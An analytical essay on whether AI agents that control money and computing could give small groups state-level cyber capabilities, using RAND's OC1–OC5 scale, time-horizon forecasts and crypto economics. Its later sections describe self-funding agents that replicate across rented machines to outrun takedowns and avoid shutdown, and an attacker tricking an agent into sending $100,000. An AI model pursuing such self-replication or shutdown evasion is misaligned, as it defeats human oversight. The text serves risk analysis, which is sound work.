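# Dual-use risk from AI agents that control money and computing: how small groups could gain state-level capabilities

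## What is the claim, and who makes it?

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends, as nuclear physics and much of chemistry can. AI agents, programs that can carry out long stretches of skilled work on their own, are also dual-use, because an agent that can find and fix weak points in its owner's software can look for weak points in anyone's. Some researchers, AI executives and security firms therefore think that a handful of people with a modest budget and good agents could soon attack power grids, hospitals or banks in ways that until now only states or very large criminal organisations could manage.

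### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model writes an instruction, and ordinary software carries it out by running a command or opening a web page. The software then returns the result to the model, which writes the next instruction.

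Suppose a birdwatching club wants a website where members can upload photographs and learn which species they saw. The secretary describes the site to an agent, gives it a prepaid card with $50 on it, and goes to bed. The agent works overnight without anyone approving the individual steps. It writes the code, rents a computer from a cloud provider (a company that rents out machines in its data centres by the hour), pays for a web address, tests the site, finds that large photographs crash it, and fixes the problem. If photographs pile up, it can rent a second machine and start a second agent there to clear the backlog.

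The card belongs to the secretary, and her bank knows who she is. A cryptocurrency wallet, by contrast, is essentially a secret number called the private key, and whoever has the key can sign payments that the network will accept. Software can store a key as easily as a person can, so an agent with a wallet can pay any supplier that takes cryptocurrency without needing a bank account.

The fault with the photographs was a nuisance, but other software flaws let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading the club's membership list. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability. The software's maker repairs it with a patch, a small update that protects only the people who install it. Criminals most often make money from such access through ransomware. They scramble the victim's files and demand payment for the key that restores them. An organisation's information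 technology (IT) is its office computers, with their email, records and invoices. Its operational technology (OT) is the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. A water company has both, and it can lose its IT for a week and still deliver water.

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with an AI system and without it. AI may only save an expert time but give a novice a new ability, so a figure for uplift means little without knowing whose uplift it measures. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public. Once someone has a copy on their own machine, the developer can't refuse their requests or shut their account, as the developer of a closed model could.

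### The argument

Its proponents rarely set the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Large attacks used to need an organisation. Somebody had to find the flaws, somebody had to write the tools, others had to run the intrusion for weeks and handle the money, and all of them had to keep quiet.
2. Agents supply skilled labour cheaply. A group that cannot recruit a programmer can rent the work by the hour.
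3. Money and computing turn into more agents. Whatever the group owns, or its agents earn or steal, buys computing, and the computing runs further agents.
4. Operators of essential services cannot strengthen their defences fast enough.
5. Some small groups want to do such harm.

The claim is that small groups using AI agents that control money and computing could soon do what only states could do before. A small group here is one to about ten people without state backing. The capabilities in question are the two highest of the five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5) that RAND, an American research institute, uses to grade cyber attackers.

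The conclusion depends on each premise in a different way. If money does not readily turn into more agents, a small group still gets cheap labour, but only as much as its savings will buy. If defenders can keep pace, defences improve along with attacks and the balance may hardly change. If nobody wants to cause harm, the capability goes unused. The conclusion also has a modest version, that more people can attack and can do it faster, and a strong version, that people with few resources can gain the capabilities of a state. Evidence for the modest version does not necessarily support the strong one, and most of what officials and companies have published supports the modest one.

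The claim concerns misuse, in which a person intends the harm, rather than misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) addresses a separate fear, that company heads, heads of state or military officials with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize a government.

### Where the idea comes from

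The worry predates language models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei traces it to a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large undertakings. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, and he feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

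*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) focused on AI itself and covered how to forecast, prevent and mitigate its misuse. It had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and technology companies. They included Amodei and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others. The warnings Amodei now gives as Anthropic's chief executive are therefore partly a continuation of that report, which is a reason to be cautious about counting the two as independent sources.

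The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most exact version of the claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom concludes that if a nuclear explosion had required only glass, a metal object and a battery, many cities would have been destroyed, because some people would have set off bombs out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

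Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology destructive enough and easy enough to use that the residual could bring about this devastation.

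The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense. His example involves a group about the size that matters here. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, that might not be a vulnerability, because most cities would probably escape. If the same group could spend the year making a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, that would be a vulnerability.

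Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis applies only partly to power cuts and paralysed hospitals. He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, and even a long regional blackout would fall far short of that. The two cases share a structure, in which an ability spreads through a population whose motives vary. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, responding before the journal version appeared, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance as the cure.

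### Who makes the claim now, and how strongly

The most official of the recent warnings is the Five Eyes (2026) statement of June 22. Six heads of cyber security agencies and directorates from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed it. They wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They also warned that delays in patching raise the risk, especially for operational systems with long update cycles. This supports the fourth premise, on slow defences.

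The Five Eyes agencies did not mention small groups or anyone gaining the power of a state. Journalists interpreted their warning differently. CyberScoop took it to mean that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking capabilities within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no secret or classified sources. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might catch up with American models. The warning fits either reading, so it is good evidence that senior officials expect more capable attackers soon, but weak evidence about who those attackers will be.

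Google's analysts base their claims on attacks they see as they happen. In 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that a maturing black market in AI tools had lowered the barrier to entry for unsophisticated and poorly resourced attackers. In May 2026, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards the "industrial-scale" use of generative models. The September edition is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), it includes the case of a suspected financially motivated attacker who used a set of agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

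Many readers will know the comparison with states from the headline of SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Its reporter, Kevin Townsend, wrote that AI lets attackers operate at a scale more typical of larger groups, such as those with ties to states, but he did not present this as a quotation from Google. Scale is also only part of what a state has, since stealing many passwords quickly is different from breaking into one well-defended network and staying there for a year.

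Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has gone further than either. At a briefing that News Anyway reported in October 2026, its head of threat intelligence, Sherrod DeGrippo, said that AI was giving socially motivated groups "the same tooling and sophistication as a state-sponsored group". This is the strong reading, stated outright as something already happening. It deserves some discount because Palo Alto Networks sells a defence service against this threat, and the briefing concerned early findings from that service. One supporting figure came from an internal test in which Unit 42's team used AI models to do in three weeks penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for flaws) that would otherwise have taken one to two years. If the figure is right, the models made professionals much faster, but the test does not show what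 an amateur could do with them.

Amodei's essay, which appeared on January 26, 2026, makes the broadest case. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei expects AI-led attacks to become the main form of cyberattack and an unprecedented threat to computer systems around the world. But he worries far more about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and there is at least some hope that defence against them can keep up. He too has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models whose power he describes, though the laws he supports would also bind his own company.

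### Do small groups want this kind of harm?

The fifth premise is about people's will to attack, whereas the earlier ones are about their ability. Its defenders rely more on probability than on observation. Suppose that *N* people can carry out some attack, and that each independently has a probability *p* of wanting to. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million and a thousand people have the ability, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of *p*. Bostrom calls it "small but appreciable"; Amodei worries that there are "potentially a large number" of malicious people of otherwise average ability.

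Amodei adds that the probability *p* varies from person to person, and that ability and motive may well be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose. If AI gives the same ability to people without that discipline, *N* rises and the average *p* may rise too.

Past cases show that the motive exists, but they show little about how common it is. Amodei cites the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001; and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. All of them wanted to kill, and none used a computer network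 to do it. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that such people would settle for causing a blackout.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who are able to carry out an attack may not do so. Disturbed individuals are unpredictable, and a biological attack may not appeal to them because it might infect the attacker, does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and takes months of patience. He answers that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers are patient, and that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

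The objection and the answer are both weaker when the weapon is software. The objection is weaker because an attacker cannot infect himself, and because an agent that works through the night makes up for some of the patience he lacks. The answer is weaker because a single release of a contagious pathogen can be enough, while one successful intrusion at one utility is a serious crime with limited reach. How many groups try and how often they try therefore matters a great deal for power, hospitals and finance. There are no figures for either.

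Most criminals want money. Extortion requires a victim who can still pay and who believes that paying will bring the files back. A regional blackout leaves no obvious person to demand money from, and it attracts the attention of intelligence services, whereas an ordinary theft might get little attention from the police. This self-interest is probably the main reason to expect far more theft than sabotage.

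It protects less well when the criminal is incompetent. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented JadePuffer, an agent-run extortion campaign. Another firm, Expel, noticed that the operator had kept no decryption keys and left no payment address, which suggests an unskilled operator. The effect on the victim was close to sabotage because the attacker had no key to sell. DeGrippo also expects more attacks from people with a grudge against a former employer or a business that let them down, and thinks a return of politically motivated hackers is "absolutely possible". Neither group usually seeks mass disruption, but a former employee of a hospital or a water company could cause a good deal of it while pursuing a private grudge.

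## What can a state do that a small group cannot?

"State-level" is a vague term unless we specify what resources a state brings to an attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, sorts hacking operations into five operational capacity levels by the people, money and time behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

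| Level | People | Money for one operation | Time | Who works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional experience | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Many individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
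| OC4 | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most |

The levels apply to operations, so one organisation can work at several levels. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they save OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

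An OC3 operation has ten people working for six months, or five person-years of labour. An OC4 operation has a hundred people working for a year, which is twenty times as much labour, but the budget per person is the same, at $100,000. The definition of OC4 also adds "vast infrastructure" and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications, much of which is not for sale.

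A small group of ten experienced criminals with $1 million is already at OC3 without any AI. The strong version of the claim is therefore true only if agents can raise such a group from OC3 to OC4. An amateur who moves from OC1 to OC2 with an agent's help supports only the modest version.

The scale is rough. It combines skill, money, staff and access into one number, and an insider counts as OC3 even with few resources, because defending against insiders takes about as much effort as defending against a criminal syndicate. RAND's researchers also built it around one crime, the theft of a model's parameters. Of the 38 methods of theft they assessed with outside experts, eight were probably out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones, so the scale is least certain at its upper levels, on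 which the strong claim depends.

### An agent that works at OC3

In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tried to define when software alone could reach this scale. They described a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), a hypothetical AI system that runs whole hacking campaigns at OC3 or above without human supervision. *When AI Runs the Operations*, their article in Just Security, summarizes the idea. A HACCA would have to do the technical work of an intrusion for weeks or months. It would also have to keep itself running by obtaining computers, coordinating its copies and surviving attempts to shut it down.

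They chose OC3 because attacks at that level are no longer opportunistic. An operation can last for months, cover every stage of an intrusion and do serious damage. Criminals at this level carried out the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. States would also start to want a system at this level, because it could gather important intelligence or prepare access to an enemy's infrastructure for a later conflict.

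OC3 is the level of a crime syndicate, so a HACCA would not by itself give anyone a state's capability, although someone who could afford many copies might come closer. The boundary between syndicates and states is also blurred. Just Security puts the minimum for OC3 at "roughly tens" of hackers, where RAND puts it at ten, and its example of OC3 is Chinese intelligence's theft of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management.

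The researchers' rough date for the first feasible HACCA is 2028 to 2030. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it is easy to reproduce. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 50 per cent, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon is *h* hours today and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *T* hours after

*d* × log₂(*T*/*h*) months.

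They set *T* at 192 hours, about a month of work. For software, they used figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. Reaching *T* would take 4.9 doublings, until late 2028. For hacking, they used test results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes around the middle of 2025 and a doubling time of eight months. Reaching *T* would then take 7.2 doublings, until the second quarter of 2030.

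Both trends have since sped up. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks to 4.7 months, this time at 80 per cent success. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had beaten that trend too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's work in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, the update found that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

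With these rates, the same formula gives mid-2027 for software and spring 2028 for hacking, one to two years earlier than before. This assumes that the working-week figure is also for 50 per cent success. The faster trends are good evidence that the original dates were too late for what the tests measure, but weaker evidence about real campaigns.

One limitation is reliability. When the required success rate was raised to 80 per cent, GPT-5.2's time horizon fell from over six hours to 55 minutes. An attacker may get only one chance at some steps, such as taking data out of a network without setting off an alarm. Other steps allow as many attempts as the attacker can pay for, so a low success rate may be good enough. The tests also have too few hard tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so it can't measure how quickly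 performance declines on longer tasks.

AI models also do worse on tasks that need judgement than on tasks with a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looked at data on how OpenAI uses AI in its own research. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

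Hacking includes tasks on both sides of this gap. An agent learns immediately whether it has broken into a network, but it may not learn that it has been detected until the defenders remove it. The trends are therefore probably a better guide to when agents will be able to break into networks than to when they will be able to stay there undetected for months.

### The parts of a state's advantage

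Labour is what an agent supplies best, and even a great power can run short of it. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited by Just Security, found that Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, because Russia had used up its initial technical resources. Training more operators takes years, whereas starting more copies of an agent takes minutes if there are computers to run them on. A single highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) might do the work of a whole organisation.

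Rare skill is harder for agents to supply, and so far they provide only some of it. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that AI lowers the cost of work for which small criminal groups might once have needed a specialist. The same article reports that Google found many AI-written exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) do not work. At OC5, the experts are years ahead of anything public. RAND lists cases in which states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. A model that has learned mostly from public material would have to invent such methods.

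An agent can reduce a small group's wage bill, but it adds to the group's funds only if it earns or steals more than it costs to run. States have far more money to spend than small groups do. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates for North Korea, a much poorer country, range from $400 million to $800 million.

A state can also hold a stock of unknown software flaws, called zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to repair them. RAND's researchers treat finding a single zero-day and having direct access to them at scale as separate abilities, and their experts disagreed widely about who has access at scale. Agents can help find flaws, and defenders report large advances in doing so with recent models. But whoever keeps a stock must also test each flaw, keep it secret and replace it when the maker repairs it.

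Much of what criminals do with agents doesn't require a stock of unknown flaws. The attackers in Information Age's report used agents to study published patches and then attack organisations that had not yet installed them. If agents make unknown flaws easy to find, they could reduce the value of a state's stock, because defenders would find and repair some of the same flaws. That would narrow the gap between states and small groups without making the small groups stronger.

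Agents provide almost none of what a state gets from spies and physical access. Intelligence services bribe or blackmail employees, place their own people in a company, tap cables and enter buildings. An agent can write a persuasive message to an employee, but it can't take a job in a control room or open a locked cabinet. This matters most for networks cut off from the internet. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the top threat. A small group with an insider already has some of this access, with or without an agent.

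Most state-backed intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. Today's agents have the endurance for this, since they do not get bored or ask for leave, but they are only partly able to avoid giving themselves away. Suppose that an agent makes a revealing mistake with probability *q* on any given day. Its chance of lasting *n* days is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1 per cent, the chance of lasting a year is under 3 per cent; if *q* is 0.1 per cent, it is about 69 per cent. The values of *q* are invented, but the calculation shows why persistence depends on very high reliability.

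A government can protect attackers from arrest, which no AI agent can do. An intelligence officer who attacks a foreign power company works from his own country with official approval, while members of a small group have to avoid the police, often in the country where they live. Agents help a little, because a group that needs three people instead of thirty has fewer who might talk. But automated attacks may also leave traces in network traffic and code that make the attackers easier to detect.

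### How many people would an operation still need?

Since labour is where agents help most, it is worth working out how far that help could go. Suppose that agents take over a share *s* of the work, and that this share then goes *k* times as fast for the people who supervise it. The whole operation speeds up by a factor known in computing as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Dividing the original staff by the speed-up gives the number of people who could finish the job in the same time. The results for an OC4 operation with 100 people are as follows.

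| Share of work automated (*s*) | People needed if *k* = 50 | People needed if *k* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 |

This example is only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured *s* or *k* for a real operation of this size. It does show that the work left to people soon limits how small the group can be. At *s* = 0.9, making the agents infinitely fast reduces the number of people needed by only two, while raising *s* to 0.95 reduces it by five. For a group of ten to be enough at *k* = 50, agents must take over about 92 per cent of the work. For one person working alone, they must take over at least 99 per cent, however fast they are.

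In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The value of *s* would be lower because it covers all the work, and people still have to choose targets, build and maintain the system that directs the agents, and make use of what the agents steal. If the tactical steps are half of the total, automating 90 per cent of them gives *s* = 0.45, and the operation still needs 56 people.

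The hundred people in RAND's OC4 operation include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hackers. If 20 of the 100 spend their time recruiting informants and entering buildings, *s* can't rise above 0.8, and at *k* = 50 the operation needs 22 people. The formula also assumes that the remaining work divides neatly among whoever is left, so a group of twelve would need to cover every skill that the agents lack. A small group could plausibly match the purely digital part of an OC4 operation well before it could match the whole operation.

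### If states use the same agents

States can buy or build agents too. Costello thinks well-resourced state hackers keep an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets. The researchers who described HACCAs expect states to be the most likely early adopters, and if the first suitable models are very large, perhaps only institutions at OC4 and OC5 could run them. On this view, agents make both states and small groups more capable, and a small group never catches up with a state. That is a fair objection to the phrase "state-level" if it means equal to states at the time.

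A hospital's safety depends on its attacker's abilities and its own defences, not on whether a foreign intelligence agency could do more. The HACCA researchers think a mid-tier criminal group might acquire skills that only the hacking unit of America's National Security Agency has today. If that happens, a hospital with today's defences will be in much greater danger, even if the agency has moved further ahead in the meantime.

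A state's lead in AI models may also be short. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and found that it was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Earlier open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. A state would have a longer lead if it relied on models that its own laboratories kept secret, and small groups would not gain a state's human sources or legal cover by getting its models.

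The reply is convincing for hospitals and small utilities, many of which already struggle to follow current security advice. It is less convincing for a well-protected bank or a military network, whose defenders may have strong agents of their own and a government to help them. A criminal does not need a state's capability to break into the weakest targets, such as a hospital with exposed passwords or badly configured systems. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of AI companies rated several methods as feasible at OC1, including exploiting these two weaknesses, because the methods succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

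## What does control of money and computing add?

An agent with a fixed budget stops when the money runs out. The birdwatching club's agent could rent no more machines once it had spent the $50 on its prepaid card. If it could also earn money, it could pay for its own computing and perhaps for more copies of itself. The third premise of the argument depends on this loop, in which agents earn the money that pays for the computing they run on.

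### How the loop works

Let *r* be the income that agents bring in for each dollar spent on running them. A group that starts with savings *F* and spends all its money on agents each round has *F* × *r*^*n* after *n* rounds. Over ten rounds, $10,000 grows to about $26,000 if *r* is 1.1 and shrinks to about $3,500 if *r* is 0.9.

An agent that only breaks even does not help a group that wants to black out a city, because it spends all its time covering its own costs. The group would do better to spend its savings on agents that work directly on the attack.

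Crime for profit is different because the attacks themselves bring in money. If an extortion gang starts with savings *F*, and its agents recover a share *r* of their costs, it can spend what they recover on more extortion and eventually fund *F*/(1 − *r*) worth of attacks. At *r* = 0.9, $10,000 funds $100,000 worth, even though the gang is running at a loss. A saboteur gets no such increase, because sabotage brings in no income.

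### Fewer people who could expose the group

A group whose AI agents can rent servers, pay bills and collect income needs fewer people. In an ordinary criminal operation, people rent the servers, open the bank accounts and move the proceeds, and any of them might inform the police, make a mistake or demand a larger share. The server company and the bank also keep records of their customer.

So far agents have replaced only some of the people an operation needs. North Korean operatives reportedly used AI tools to get remote IT jobs at more than 320 firms and to do most of the work. They still needed people in the United States to keep laptops running so that the operatives would appear to be there. A state can recruit such helpers more safely than a small group can.

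A group whose agent pays its own expenses has fewer potential witnesses, but more of its activity is on record. Cloud companies log who rents what, and most cryptocurrencies record every payment in public. Police have become steadily better at following those payments.

### What cryptocurrency adds

A blockchain, the technology behind most cryptocurrencies, is a list of payments that many computers each keep a copy of and update by agreement. Some blockchains also store smart contracts, which are programs that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out when set conditions are met. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that four properties of this technology create new kinds of harm when agents can use it:

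- **Sovereignty.** No bank or government stands in the middle of a payment, so there is usually nobody who can block it or freeze the account.
- **Immutability.** Nobody can reverse a payment once the network has accepted it, and in most cases nobody can change or delete a smart contract, including the person who wrote it.
- **Pseudonymity.** Payments are tied to an address, which is a string of characters, rather than to a name.
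- **Trustless transactions.** A smart contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other.

The last property is the most relevant to a small group's need for outsiders. Criminals tend not to trust one another, and they can't go to court if a partner fails to pay. Marino and Juels fear that guaranteed payment would make it easier for an agent to attract suppliers, such as people who sell stolen passwords. An honest company that sells computing through a smart contract could be drawn in too, because it might never learn that its customer was an agent, let alone who was behind it.

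Irreversible transfers can also hurt the agent's owner. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give someone a tip worth $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in cryptocurrency. A group that let an agent hold its funds could lose them through a similar mistake or attack, and no bank could reverse the transfer.

Marino and Juels accept that each property has gaps. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money often have to identify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. Investigators can sometimes work out who controls an address from the public record. The Ethereum network has undone supposedly final transactions at least once. Marino and Juels think such gaps would make the harms milder, and base several of their proposed defences on them.

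They also consider the objection that these are old cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator. They answer that agents have properties of their own, including the ability to work at great scale and a tendency to make mistakes. For a small group the objection is largely right, since criminals have had cryptocurrency for years, but agents do give the group more labor to use it.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the academic group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and with computing that no single company controls could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". They say researchers still need to find out which threats from this combination are realistic. They also conclude that meaningful integration of AI and cryptocurrency is at a very early stage, and that cryptocurrency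 is not yet widely used for payments. Ari Juels co-wrote the earlier paper and co-edited this survey, so the two warnings aren't independent.

### From a paid-for agent to one that pays for itself

A self-funding agent is one whose income covers the cost of running it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding case, an AI system that could keep itself running indefinitely without human involvement. It would need to work without a person watching (operational independence), get and spend enough money or computing to keep running (resource autonomy), move or copy itself between machines so that no single company or agency can easily shut it down (persistence), and change its methods when conditions change (adaptive capability).

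They arrange the route to such an agent in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools | A human sponsor | Ending the program or cancelling its accounts |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | The agent | Shutting down the machine or account it runs on |
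| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and continue there | The agent and its copies | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies, tools and code | The agent and its copies | The same, against an agent that adapts to each countermeasure |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost over some period, such as a week:

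E[*R*] ≥ *C*_op = *C*_inf + *C*_tool + *C*_cloud + *C*_tx + *C*_retry

*R* is revenue, and E[*R*] is its average over good and bad weeks. *C*_inf is the cost of running the language model (inference). *C*_tool covers outside tools and paid services, *C*_cloud covers rented machines and storage, and *C*_tx covers fees on cryptocurrency payments. *C*_retry is money lost to failed attempts.

An agent's success rate can determine whether it makes money. If each attempt at a job costs *c*, succeeds with probability *s* and pays *v* only on success, the agent covers its costs on average when *v* is at least *c*/*s*. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore needs jobs that pay at least twice the cost of an attempt, while one that succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time needs jobs that pay at least forty times the cost and customers who will tolerate the failures.

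The condition for Level 3 is a race:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The number of copies grows only if new ones start faster than companies and police remove old ones. If each copy of an agent starts another every ten days on average and lasts an average of two weeks before someone shuts it down, the expected number of copies doubles about every 24 days. If defenders cut the average life to one week, the number halves about every 16 days.

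Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee survival. If copies are created and removed at random, at constant rates and independently of one another, a family that starts with *n* copies dies out with probability (λ_takedown/λ_spawn)^*n*. With the first set of numbers above, a family that starts with one copy has a 71 per cent chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has about a 3 per cent chance.

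Real copies would probably not be independent. If they all use a closed model through one account, the developer can stop them all by closing that account. Copies that run an open-weight model avoid this problem, but the largest such models are hundreds of gigabytes in size and need expensive machines, so each copy costs more. The race also depends on the break-even condition, because somebody has to pay for every new copy.

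Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the copies' money. Each copy could keep its own wallet, all of them could share one with the developer, or each could keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the second and third arrangements to come first because those make the developer money.

A malicious group would presumably have the same preference and little use for a Level 4 agent, because it wants the income and wants its agents to attack the targets it picks. Level 2 is enough for that if someone in the group can restart an agent when a provider shuts it down. Levels 3 and 4 matter more for agents that keep running after their owner no longer controls them.

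### How much could agents earn?

Qu and colleagues give two figures for the break-even formula. One agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. Another system, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, a 168-hour week would cost $168, leaving a surplus of about $32.

At $32 a week, one agent would need about 600 years to save $1 million, the budget RAND gives for an OC3 operation. Saving the $10 million for an OC4 operation would take about 6,000 years.

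This is only a rough guide to scale. The two figures come from unrelated systems, and nobody has shown that MiniMax's model could run the blogging agent at that price. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and the $1-an-hour figure is MiniMax's own claim. If the $1 excludes tools, servers, fees or failed attempts, the $32 has to cover them.

The calculation also assumes that the agent saves its surplus, but a group that understood the loop would reinvest it. Turning $168 into $200 is a return of 19 per cent a week, which would produce $1 million in about 50 weeks. By the last week, though, the group would be running about 5,000 agents and publishing about ten million blog posts a week. Readers and advertisers would not pay the ten cents a post that they paid for the first 2,000, and the operators of the sites hosting the posts would probably notice.

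The total that agents can earn before the market is full therefore matters much more than what one agent makes. The market for small, legal jobs of this kind probably fills up quickly. A group that wants a budget the size of a state's within a few years would almost certainly have to turn to theft or fraud, where a single success can bring in a large sum.

Agents have also done poorly in tests of lawful work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on whole freelance projects, such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues report that Manus, one of the leading agents when the benchmark appeared in 2025, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. The same agents were much better at narrower jobs such as writing code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the RLI score is a baseline and no longer measures what agents can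 do.

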